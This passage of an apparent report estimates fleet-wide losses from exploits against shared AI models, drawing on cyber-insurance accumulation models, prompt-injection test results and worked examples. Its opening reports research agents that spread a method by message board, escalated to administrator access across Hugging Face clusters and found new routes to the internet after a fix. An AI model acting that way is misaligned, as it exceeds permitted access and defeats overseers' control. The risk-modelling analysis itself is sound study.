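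A message board also spreads behaviour differently from a chain of emails. After one agent posted a working method, participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, because hundreds of other agents could read the same post. An estimate for agents that share a workspace should assume that one post can reach all of them at once, and that most active readers could be compromised together.

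The agents moved faster than the people responding to them. They went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

An earlier fix had failed. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took the compromised software store offline on 5 July, replaced it and blocked the known weaknesses. Tests resumed on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages and another route to the internet. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

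## How cyber insurers model correlated losses and what carries over to AI

Cyber insurers cover thousands of firms that depend on the same software, so they have to estimate what a single failure could cost across all those policies. They call this "accumulation risk". *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI* (cash.ch) gives an example from the reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers: three providers controlled about 70% of the world's cloud infrastructure in 2024, so one outage could bring claims from otherwise unrelated customers.

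Insurers estimate their exposure to correlated cyber losses with accumulation models. These models estimate almost the same thing as a fleet damage estimate, but they count only the losses that insurers would have to pay.

### How an accumulation model works

The modeller starts with a catalogue of events that could affect many policyholders at once. Laux and colleagues at CyberCube describe each event by an attacker, a method, a single point of failure and an impact. For example, a criminal group might tamper with an update to a payroll program to encrypt the files of every company that installs it. The modeller also assigns each event a yearly probability.

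For each event, the modeller identifies the footprint, meaning the insured firms that depend on the failed technology. Some will be unaffected because they had already installed a fix or switched their machines off, so the modeller estimates the chance that each firm is affected. The modeller then estimates each affected firm's loss and how much of it the policy covers. If a firm loses $3 million under a policy with a $100,000 deductible and a $2 million limit, the insurer pays $2 million and the firm bears the rest.

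Here is an invented catalogue of three events for an insurer with 10,000 policies. A real catalogue would contain many more.

| Event | Yearly probability | Firms in footprint | Chance each is affected | Average payout | Total payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at a cloud provider | 5% | 4,000 | 10% | $200,000 | $80 million |
| Faulty update to a security program | 2% | 1,500 | 60% | $300,000 | $270 million |
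| Self-spreading malware | 0.6% | 7,000 | 15% | $2 million | $2.1 billion |

The last step turns the catalogue into a curve of total loss against yearly probability. If the events are independent, in any given year the insurer has a 7.5% chance of an event that costs at least $80 million, a 2.6% chance of one that costs at least $270 million and a 0.6% chance of one that costs $2.1 billion. Together, the three events cost an average of $22 million a year, or $2,200 per policy.

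European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. For this insurer, that means being able to pay $2.1 billion. But if the malware event had a yearly probability of 0.4% instead of 0.6%, it would be rarer than 1 in 200, and the amount would drop to $270 million. No record of past attacks is long enough to distinguish 0.4% from 0.6%, so the modeller's judgement about one rare event can change the capital requirement almost eightfold.

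The columns correspond closely to the quantities in a fleet estimate. The yearly probability is p, the chance of being affected is r × t × g, and the payout is s after applying the policy terms. The model also captures dependence between firms, because one event hits its whole footprint in the same year, like the common shock in the earlier formula.

### The monoculture paper and the two kinds of correlation

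Concern about shared software became prominent in 2003, the year of the Slammer and Blaster worms. Dan Geer and six other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems and were therefore vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time. They suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. The paper's publisher was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members included competitors of Microsoft.

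*CyberInsecurity* made a qualitative case and did not model losses. A market-share limit like the one it proposed can guarantee little protection, since an attack on an operating system with a 50% share could still disable half the machines.

Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria gave the problem a mathematical form in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, which they presented in 2006. They separated correlation within a firm, where one cause disables many of the firm's own systems, from correlation across firms, where one cause produces claims from many policyholders. Their examples fall into four groups:

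| | Systems within a firm mostly fail separately | Systems within a firm fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Firms mostly fail separately | Hardware faults | Attacks by insiders |
| Firms fail together | Spyware and phishing | Worms and viruses |

Böhme and Kataria modeled correlation within a firm with a beta-binomial distribution, in which the failure probability varies at random from one period to the next but is the same for all of the firm's computers within a period. Suppose a firm has ten computers that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same period is one in ten billion. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two of them, it is about 1.3%. For correlation across firms, Böhme and Kataria used a t-copula, a formula that links the firms' losses so that extreme ones tend to coincide.

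Correlation within a firm makes a ruinous loss more likely, so the firm will pay more for cover, but correlation across firms makes cover more expensive because the insurer must hold more capital. If investors want an 8% annual return on the $2.1 billion of capital in the invented portfolio, that adds $16,800 to the price of each policy, although the expected loss is only $2,200. Böhme and Kataria concluded that cyber insurance works best for risks with high correlation within firms and low correlation across them, such as attacks by insiders.

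By this standard, an AI agent that a single firm has set up with excessive permissions would be a fairly good risk to insure. A fleet-wide exploit belongs in the same category as worms and viruses, at least where a firm runs several agents on the same model.

Böhme and Kataria drew their data from honeypots, which are decoy computers. The data can show whether attacks arrive in different places at the same time, but not how much business interruption they cause, because decoys don't run a business. The correlation of attempted attacks may differ from the correlation of losses.

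### The Lloyd's scenario of 2017

*Counting the cost*, which the London insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling company Cyence published in July 2017, applied the method to a mass software vulnerability. In the scenario, an analyst leaves a report on a train. The report describes a flaw in every version of an operating system with 45% of the market. Criminals buy the report and use it to build exploits.

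Lloyd's and Cyence put the average economic loss at $9.7 billion for a large version of the event and $28.7 billion for an extreme one. Insurers would pay about $0.8 billion of the first and $2.1 billion of the second, or 7% to 8%. Firms with too little cover or none would bear the rest.

These figures are averages across simulated outcomes, and they are highly uncertain. A second scenario in the same report, in which attackers disrupt a cloud provider, had an average economic loss of $53 billion in its extreme version, with a range from about $16 billion to $121 billion. That range is about eightfold even though the modellers had fixed the sequence of events in advance. Estimates for AI are likely to be even less precise because the sequence of events is itself unsettled.

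### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Two real events have since tested such estimates. In June 2017, Russian military hackers tampered with an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. The update installed NotPetya, malware that destroyed data and spread through company networks using a Windows flaw and stolen passwords. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world by sending out a faulty update. It disabled about 8.5 million devices, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026).

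| | NotPetya | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Machines affected | No reliable worldwide count; about 49,000 at the shipping company Maersk | About 8.5 million |
| Economic loss | More than $10 billion | $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, without Microsoft |
| Insured loss | About $3 billion | $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion of that $5.4 billion |
| Insured share | About 30% | 10% to 20% |

The figures come from different methods. Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg that the $10 billion figure was a US government assessment. Greenberg lists losses of $870 million at Merck, $400 million at FedEx's European subsidiary, $384 million at Saint-Gobain, $300 million at Maersk and $188 million at Mondelez. Those five add up to only about a fifth of the government's total, so most of it consists of losses that outsiders can't check. Property Claim Services,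 which compiles losses for the insurance industry, estimated the insured part.

The $5.4 billion estimate comes from Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages. It identified the Fortune 500 companies affected by the update, about a quarter of the list, and estimated the loss for each industry. The economic loss in the table therefore covers only those companies, while the 8.5 million machines belonged to owners worldwide, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful cost per machine. CyberCube estimated the worldwide insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion.

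The number of machines affected is a poor guide to damage. NotPetya probably affected far fewer machines than CrowdStrike's update, but it destroyed their data, whereas staff could restore a computer that CrowdStrike's update had crashed by deleting one file. CrowdStrike also withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so computers that were switched off during that time escaped.

Losses also varied widely between firms. According to Parametrix, the average was about $6 million for an affected manufacturer and $143 million for an airline. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million. If a single faulty file can cause such different losses, an accumulation model needs at least a separate payout figure for each industry.

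NotPetya is the closer comparison for an AI exploit because it was meant to cause harm. It also shows how a catalogue of dependencies can omit the important one. A modeller who grouped customers by operating system in 2016 would have counted nearly every company in the world as exposed. The firms that suffered most had an office in Ukraine that used the same local accounting program. A fleet-wide exploit might similarly enter through a connector or add-on installed in only some deployments of the model.

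About 90% of the insured loss from NotPetya was "silent cyber", meaning it came from property and other policies that insurers hadn't written with cyberattacks in mind. Zurich Insurance refused a claim from Mondelez, arguing that NotPetya was an act of war, and the two companies settled in 2022. Merck's insurers used a similar argument against a claim of about $1.4 billion, and a New Jersey appeals court rejected it in 2023. Lloyd's now requires cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers' records may therefore omit most of the damage from the saboteurs who matter most for estimating extreme losses.

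### Exclusions and silent cover for AI

Insurers now face the same question about AI. Leung and colleagues use the term "silent AI" for losses under policies whose wording neither includes nor excludes AI. They expect insurers to resolve the ambiguity much as they did for silent cyber, by explicitly covering AI in some policies and excluding it from others.

Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, has made it easier to exclude AI losses. Since 1 January 2026, insurers have been able to attach one of three optional forms (CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08) that exclude losses arising from generative AI from general liability policies. These policies mainly pay for injury and damage to other people, so the exclusions would matter if an exploited agent defamed somebody. If an attacker emptied a firm's mailbox, the firm would normally claim on its cyber policy. Cueto cites an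 August 2026 Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how existing cyber policy wording applies to AI.

Some insurers have gone further than Verisk. W. R. Berkley, for example, filed a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers' liability, professional liability and fiduciary policies.

To map the market, Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gives 1,430 combinations. Three people coded each one from public material:

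| Public position | Combinations | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit cover | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| Not applicable, or too little evidence | 969 | 67.8% |

Among the 461 combinations with any position, 52.7% offer cover, but this is not the share of AI losses that insurers would pay. The coders counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might contain conditions that the page leaves out. Leung and colleagues treat the figure as an upper bound. The list of threats also divides some risks finely. For example, it counts direct and indirect prompt injection separately, so an insurer that covers one broad kind of failure can be counted as covering many threats.

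The exclusions are hard to count for a similar reason. The coders counted only three threats in the matrix as excluded by Verisk's forms, compared with 39 for Berkley's, because they included only those that the published wording captures directly, though insurers could read it far more broadly.

One of the 55 threats is businesses' reliance on a few AI models. Cyber policies and two AI policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude this threat, so one affected firm might have a claim. But no public product in the study covers the combined losses that the failure of one of these models would cause across many insurers' clients.

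### Why insurers find a shared model hard to cover

According to Leung and colleagues, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but can't readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affects many clients at once. Aon earns money by arranging cover, so it has a commercial interest in clients taking AI risk seriously, but a warning that insurers can't readily price the risk doesn't obviously help Aon sell cover for it.

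Leung and colleagues test this view against six conditions for an insurable risk. Failures of a shared model meet the condition that losses occur at random, and customers can't cause them deliberately. But the failures violate the conditions that losses are independent, that the maximum loss is bounded, and that customers can afford the premium. For the last condition, Leung and colleagues expect that no customer would pay a premium that reflected the largest correlated loss.

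An insurer's loss can't exceed the sum of its policy limits, provided the contracts hold, although damage across the economy may have no obvious ceiling. Armilla, a company that sells AI liability cover, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. A thousand policies with that limit could cost up to $25 billion in one event, enough to ruin most insurers. Insurers can reduce this maximum loss by selling fewer policies or setting lower limits, but lower limits leave customers to bear more of the damage. Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, manages its exposure partly through a limit on each guarantee.

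The affordability condition is more serious, because customers in the invented portfolio would have to pay about $19,000 for a policy with an expected loss of $2,200. The Geneva Association, a research body that insurers fund, found that more than two thirds of surveyed businesses would pay at least 10% more in premiums for AI cover. A willingness to pay 10% more helps little if correlation multiplies the price by eight or nine. But an insurer can share the risk with investors, who may accept a lower return on it if they hold many unrelated risks.

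Leung and colleagues compare six ways to share the risk, from indemnities that AI providers give their customers to a government scheme like the one for terrorism in the United States. One option is a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a defined event occurs. For a hurricane, the trigger can be a measured wind speed. AI has no agreed equivalent, and a trigger based on a provider's outage or withdrawal of a model may not match customers' losses. For example, a theft through an exploit wouldn't set off an outage trigger if it left no trace in the service or in the user's conversation.

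### Where an exploit fits in CyberCube's event families

CyberCube has started to build a catalogue for AI. Laux and colleagues sort events into six families:

- legal exposure from the way a model was built, such as copyright claims
- wrong or harmful output that a person then acts on
- bad decisions that an AI system carries out itself
- failures with physical consequences, such as a robot injuring a worker
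- adversarial exploitation, which includes prompt injection, jailbreaks and deepfakes
- failure or compromise of the technology that many systems depend on.

A fleet-wide exploit fits both the fifth family, because of its method, and the sixth, because of how many deployments it affects. Laux and colleagues put the Hugging Face break-in under the third, because OpenAI's agents acted on their own. These categories help an insurer check which of its policies might cover a claim. A loss model, though, must include each event only once, or it will count the damage twice.

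The sixth family also mixes exploits with events that need a different calculation. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which became unavailable three days after its release in June 2026 and returned on 1 July after negotiations with the US government. Every customer lost access at once, so the damage resembles that of an outage.

Laux and colleagues present their framework as a starting point. It currently supplies only the list of events for an accumulation model, without probabilities or loss figures for any of the families.

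### How the 2026 loss figures were made

The largest estimate comes from AIUC, which sells liability cover of up to $50 million for AI agents. In 2026 it put the cost of an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion, roughly ten times the US government's estimate for NotPetya.

Anthropic had about 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in a year. If a $100 billion loss fell entirely on them, each would lose roughly $8.4 million on average. Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike update cost affected Fortune 500 companies an average of about $44 million each, but most of Anthropic's customers are probably much smaller. So $100 billion isn't absurd for an event that reaches nearly all of a leading developer's large customers and does lasting harm. It would be a poor estimate for an exploit that compromises 1% of them, because each victim would have to lose an average of $840 million.

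An event's yearly probability affects the expected annual loss as much as its size does. An event that costs $100 billion adds $1 billion a year if its probability is 1%, and $100 million if it is 0.1%.

Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen took a different approach in *The AI resilience challenge*, published in November 2026. According to Cueto, the researchers interviewed 50 experts, of whom 36 were Zurich executives. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* adds that Zurich commissioned the study. The interviews led to a framework with four zones, which depend on how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread:

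| Zone | Kind of loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | Limited and understandable, so existing insurance can in principle cover it |
| 2 | An identifiable cause that can affect many companies at once |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability |
| 4 | Systemic losses whose size and causes nobody can determine in advance |

An exploit against a shared model starts in the second zone because its cause is identifiable, and it could move into the fourth if it spreads between agents. The zones can help an insurer decide what to cover, but interviews with its own executives can't establish how likely or costly an event would be. Zurich also sells commercial insurance, and analysts at Evercore ISI have listed it among the five insurers most exposed to AI claims.

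The study's more useful contribution is to distinguish concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many firms depend on the same provider or model. Correlation means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) notes that correlated failures may emerge as a pattern in claims, complaints and lawsuits rather than as a single event. An accumulation model that starts from a named provider would miss them. The attacks that transferred between model families and the wrong answers that models from different developers shared are evidence that this kind of correlation exists, but they don't show how much it would cost.

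Swiss Re's *AI and supply chains open new pathways to systemic stress* (2026) analyzed the risk reports of 91 large American companies and found that they described 24% more links between their risks than in 2019. The increase may reflect more careful disclosure as well as greater dependence.

### Actual claims and the view that the warnings are overblown

The press has also reported the opposite view, that warnings of an AI catastrophe are overblown. Actual insurance claims give this view some support. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes an Allianz Commercial report that found AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. The cases Allianz was tracking could together cost the industry about $100 million, a thousandth of AIUC's figure.

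Those cases include vehicle accidents blamed on faulty AI safety systems and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Neither kind resembles an exploit that compromises thousands of agents. Allianz argues that the known losses understate the problem because claims staff may record an AI failure as a cyber, liability or crime claim. This is plausible, but such claims would mostly add to the count of ordinary losses, because a catastrophe across thousands of firms would be much harder to overlook.

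Incident counts are not enough to estimate losses either. IT-Online reports that Allianz cites a yearly count by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which rose from 179 incidents in 2023 to 453 in 2025. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen found annual growth of between 29.7% and 62.2% in four databases of incidents and lawsuits. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he warns that this growth also reflects wider use of AI and changes in reporting, and should not be read as an estimate of losses.

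Sceptics correctly point out that no insurer has demonstrated a catastrophic loss from a shared model, and that many of the warnings come from companies that profit from concern. Asia Insurance Review reported, for example, that Armilla and the reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote about "inherent correlation across seemingly diverse portfolios". Still, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about a rare event. If the yearly probability were 10%, the chance of four years without one would be 66%. Even at a yearly probability of 50%, it would be about one in 16. The short record therefore rules out only the highest estimates and gives no support to any particular lower figure.

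Leung and colleagues propose a test that could count against their position. If a provider's failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market, the correlation problem would be smaller than insurers now assume. The CrowdStrike outage was such a case for conventional software, since insurers paid claims without a crisis. But it was accidental, brief and mostly reversible, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a destructive attack.

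### What an AI damage estimate can borrow

An analyst can reuse the structure of a cyber insurer's accumulation model for AI almost unchanged. Cyber and AI estimates both need a defined event, the set of firms or deployments it could affect, the chance that each is harmed, and the resulting loss. Both should also produce a curve showing possible losses and their probabilities rather than a single average.

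The catalogue needs more than one entry for each kind of exploit. The conventional model can treat every computer running the vulnerable version of a program as at risk. But whether an AI exploit works also depends on the system prompt and the number of tries, as the transfer tests showed. The analyst could list weak, moderate and strong versions of the exploit, each with its own probability, transfer rate and guard pass rate.

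Models of natural catastrophes already work this way. They simulate storms of different strengths and use a curve for each type of building to relate wind speed to the share of the building's value destroyed. AI exploits have no agreed equivalent of wind speed. The closest candidate would be the share of a fixed set of test deployments that an exploit compromises. Researchers could measure this before anyone used the exploit in an attack.

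Claims history carries over only in part. Insurers have no record of a fleet-wide exploit, so past claims can't supply its probability, the transfer rate or the guard pass rate. Records from the new AI policies help little. Leung and colleagues note that Armilla and AIUC have sold cover for less than two policy years, and that Munich Re doesn't publish detailed losses for its older product. They also cite a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, in which insurers' products bore little relation to what had gone wrong. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which didn't appear in the incidents, and three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

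Older cyber claims could still help estimate severity. A stolen mailbox exposes much the same correspondence whether a criminal guessed the password or an injected instruction made the assistant send it out. An analyst could therefore use claims for fraudulent payments, stolen records and interrupted business to estimate what each type of compromised deployment might lose. The analyst would have to add back the deductible and any loss above the policy limit, since payment records include neither. The loss per victim may also be higher in a mass attack than in separate incidents, because thousands of victims need the same investigators and lawyers in the same week, or lower if the attacker has no time to exploit each victim fully.

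Insurers' software inventories are less useful for AI, because an outside scan reveals little about how a company uses a model. But insurers can ask clients for information as a condition of cover. Eling recommends that insurers examine model testing, human oversight and governance before they sell a policy. They could also ask each client for the model version, the tools its agents can use and the results of a standard set of exploit tests, run with the guards off and then on. Results from a few hundred clients using the same model would give the first direct measurements of how often one exploit works across real deployments.

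## A worked estimate for a hypothetical fleet

Nobody has the data to estimate the damage for a real fleet, but an estimate for a hypothetical fleet can show which inputs matter most and how wrong the answer could be. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends splitting the path to harm into measurable steps and giving each a number. It argues that a forecast of "significant" harm is hard to prove wrong and therefore does little to improve the next forecast.

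Every input to the estimate below is illustrative. The fleet has 10,000 deployments of one hosted model. The exploit is planted text that makes a deployment act against its own user, so the total loss is the sum of the losses from each deployment.

### The loss from one exploit

| Type of deployment | Number | r | t | g | Severity | Compromised | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chatbots | 6,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $1,000 | 75 | $0.075 million |
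| Assistants that read outside content and private data | 3,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | $50,000 | 360 | $18 million |
| Agents that can also act | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | $500,000 | 96 | $48 million |
| Whole fleet | 10,000 | | | | | 531 | $66 million |

For the acting agents, the loss formula gives 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 96 compromised deployments, which at $500,000 each is a loss of $48 million. These agents have the lowest g, on the assumption that owners guard them more carefully. The chatbots have a low r because the planted text reaches them only when a user pastes it in.

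The acting agents make up 10% of the fleet and account for about 73% of the loss. The chatbots make up 60% of the fleet but account for only about 0.1% of the loss, so doubling the fraction of chatbots that the exploit reaches would raise the number of compromised deployments by 14% and barely change the loss.

If the exploit compromised every deployment, the loss would be $656 million, about ten times the estimate. An analyst who ignored the three groups and multiplied fleet-wide averages of the four factors would get $42 million, about a third too low.

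Now suppose the exploit gets past every guard layer, so that g is 1 throughout. The number of compromised deployments rises from 531 to 1,190, and the loss triples to about $196 million. The loss grows faster than the count because the acting agents relied most on their guards. Compromised agents increase from 96 to 320, while compromised chatbots and assistants only double.

### The average year and the worst year in a hundred

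These losses occur only if somebody finds the exploit and uses it. If the chance of that is 5% a year, the expected yearly loss is 5% of $66 million, or about $3.3 million.

The 5% is invented, like the other inputs. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says the only way to estimate how strongly extreme AI losses coincide is to use evidence from other events, such as cloud outages and compromised software suppliers.

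The same $3.3 million average can come with very different bad years:

| How deployments fail | Average yearly loss | One-in-a-hundred-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same yearly rates | $3.3 million | About $6 million |
| Together, with separate guards | $3.3 million | About $66 million |
| Together, with one shared guard | $3.3 million | About $196 million |

In the first row, each acting agent has a 0.48% chance of being compromised each year (5% of 0.096). In a typical year, attackers compromise about five agents and 18 assistants. In a very bad year, they compromise roughly ten or eleven agents, and the loss is about $6 million.

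In the second row, the exploit costs about $66 million in one year out of 20 and nothing in the other years. Random variation in how many agents are compromised would change the $66 million by a few million dollars.

For the third row, suppose one company supplies every guard. Its product has a strict setting for acting agents, which misses 30% of exploits, and a looser one for the other deployments, which misses the same 30% and another 20%. Within each setting, the product either stops an exploit everywhere or misses it everywhere. The fleet then has a 1.5% chance each year of losing $196 million and a 1% chance of losing $36 million. The guards stop as many exploits on average as before, but sharing them triples the one-in-a-hundred-year loss.

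These results are sensitive to the 5% annual probability. If it were 0.5%, the common-shock fleet's one-in-a-hundred-year loss would be zero, but its expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years would still be $33 million.

Policyholders of the insurer Coalition made cyber claims at a rate of 1.54% in 2025, with an average loss of $116,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). If 10,000 such firms each owned one deployment in the fleet, their ordinary claims would total about $18 million a year. On average, the exploit would add less than a fifth to that annual total, but in the year it struck it would cost almost four times as much as the ordinary claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes insuring these two kinds of loss separately, with private cover for everyday harm from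 agents and a public or pooled scheme for systemic shocks.

### How the invented inputs compare with measurements

None of the studies described so far measures the reached fraction, r, for a real fleet. The values of 0.6 and 0.8 are guesses based on what such deployments have permission to read.

**Transfer rate.** The most general template in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* worked in 33% to 58% of scenarios on five models, a range that includes the invented values of 0.4 and 0.5. These values may be too high for a well-defended model. In the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues recorded successful attacks in all 37 scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro but in only 13 on Claude Opus 4.5. Even an exploit that worked in all 13 would have a transfer rate of 35%.

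**Guard pass rate.** Developers have begun to publish attack success rates with and without safeguards. Dividing the rate with safeguards by the rate without them gives a rough value for g. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment and compared the extension's original safeguards with improved ones. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* has figures for a newer model, and VentureBeat also reported results for a model that operates a whole computer.

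| Model and test | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser, original safeguards | 8.0% | 7.6% | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser, improved safeguards | 8.0% | 1.4% | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.02 |

The invented values of 0.3 and 0.5 lie in the middle of a very wide range. The measured ratio only approximates g, because the developer was testing its own products and an adaptive attacker may switch attacks once the safeguards are on. Filters that owners install themselves may do worse. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three freely available detectors on injections hidden in documents. The detectors missed most of the injections that worked on two small open models, which puts g above 0.5.

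Insurance claims are the nearest substitute for data on what a compromised agent costs. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* analysed 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024. The average incident cost $264,000 at firms with less than $2 billion in revenue and $10.3 million at larger ones. At the smaller firms, incidents from the leading causes other than ransomware, which include hijacked business email and fraudulent wire transfers, cost between $38,000 and $171,000 on average. The estimate of $50,000 for an assistant is therefore plausible, but the $500,000 for an acting agent looks high for a small firm and low for a large one.

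Claims also leave out incidents too small to report, so they may overstate the loss from a typical compromise. But they support the example's uneven distribution of losses, since large companies made 2% of the claims and accounted for 51% of the cost.

The severity in the formula has to be the mean, even though most victims lose much less. In an older set of NetDiligence claims reported by S&P Global, incidents at small businesses cost $175,000 on average, but the median was $36,000. Using the median would have underestimated the total by a factor of almost five.

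### Changing one input at a time

The $66 million estimate changes as follows when one input varies across a plausible range and the others stay fixed. The range for r is invented. The high value for severity is $4.99 million, the global average cost of a data breach in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), and the low value is Coalition's average.

| Input | Low value | Loss | High value | Loss |
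|---|---|---|---|---|
| r for assistants and acting agents | 0.2 | $18 million | 1 | $90 million |
| t for all deployments | 0.33 | $54 million | 0.58 | $96 million |
| g for all deployments | 0.02 | $4 million | 0.95 | $186 million |
| Severity for acting agents | $116,000 | $29 million | $4.99 million | $497 million |

The guard pass rate and the acting agents' severity affect this estimate far more than the transfer rate, t, partly because the range for t comes from one unusually general template. A typical exploit would probably transfer less well.

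Newer models may fall outside these ranges. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test by Gray Swan the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If t × g were 2% for every deployment, the exploit would compromise 58 of them and cost about $10 million. But Gray Swan's figure isn't a transfer rate, because it counts failed attacks. A more robust model may mainly lower the yearly chance that anyone finds an exploit, and the rare exploit that works could still transfer widely.

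The example also assumes that compromised agents don't infect others. Suppose the assistants and acting agents read one another's output, and each compromised one infects 0.5 others on average while nearly all are still uninfected. With the earlier formula for spread, the exploit compromises about 860 deployments instead of 531, and the loss rises to about $121 million. Capping the loss from each acting agent at $50,000 would cut the original estimate from $66 million to $23 million.

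### The error range

In a real estimate, all four factors would be uncertain. Suppose the true value of each very probably lies between a third of the analyst's estimate and three times that estimate. If all four estimates were too low by a factor of three, the total would be too low by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. But independent errors are seldom all in the same direction, and an overestimate of one factor partly cancels an underestimate of another.

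Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. Four equal errors therefore produce a range twice as wide on a logarithmic scale as one error does. Since each input is uncertain by a factor of three, the total is uncertain by a factor of 3² = 9, and the $66 million estimate represents a range from about $7 million to about $600 million.

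The top of that range is somewhat too high, because r, t and g can't exceed 1. The acting agents' r of 0.8, for example, can rise by at most a quarter. A loss of $600 million would require nearly the whole fleet to be compromised, or much larger losses per victim. The yearly average is even less certain, because it also depends on the chance that somebody uses such an exploit. If that chance, estimated at 5%, is also known only to within a factor of three, the $3.3 million average is accurate only to within a factor of about 12.

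The rule also assumes that the errors are independent. An analyst who is too optimistic about the guards may also be too optimistic about permissions, and then the errors reinforce each other and the true range is wider than a factor of nine.

### Which measurements would narrow it most

A factor of three is generous for some of these inputs. The published values of g run from 0.02 to 0.95, and an analyst who knew nothing else about a fleet's guards could do no better than a factor of about seven around the middle of that range. The two average severities in the table above are about as far apart. This is how the error in the total changes as the analyst measures different factors:

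| r and t known to within | g known to within | s known to within | Total known to within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

Measuring g alone reduces the estimate's total error more than measuring both r and t, because g's error is the largest and accounts for most of the total. It may also be the easiest of the three to measure, because a provider can run one test with its guards off and then on, and the result applies to every deployment behind those guards.

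Severity is harder to measure. *Exaggeration per record*, by Cyentia, a firm that analyses security incident data, tested estimating the loss from a breach by multiplying the number of records by an average cost per record. These estimates had about a 37% chance of being wrong by a factor of ten or more. Errors for individual victims partly cancel across 96 agents, though less so when losses are heavy-tailed.

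An inventory of permissions would improve the estimate more than a better average would. If 300 of the 3,000 assistants could make payments and stood to lose $500,000 each, the estimate would rise by $16 million, or about a quarter, even though the analyst had misclassified only 3% of the fleet. Owners of the acting agents could list each agent's payment limit and the accounts it can use.

The transfer rate comes next, and measuring it would require the test described earlier, on several hundred system prompts. Providers' records may be the best source for the reached fraction, r. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers work with model providers to collect usage data such as the number of API calls, much as car insurers collect driving data. The number of calls wouldn't be enough to estimate r, but a provider could also record how many deployments regularly pass web pages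 or incoming email to the model.
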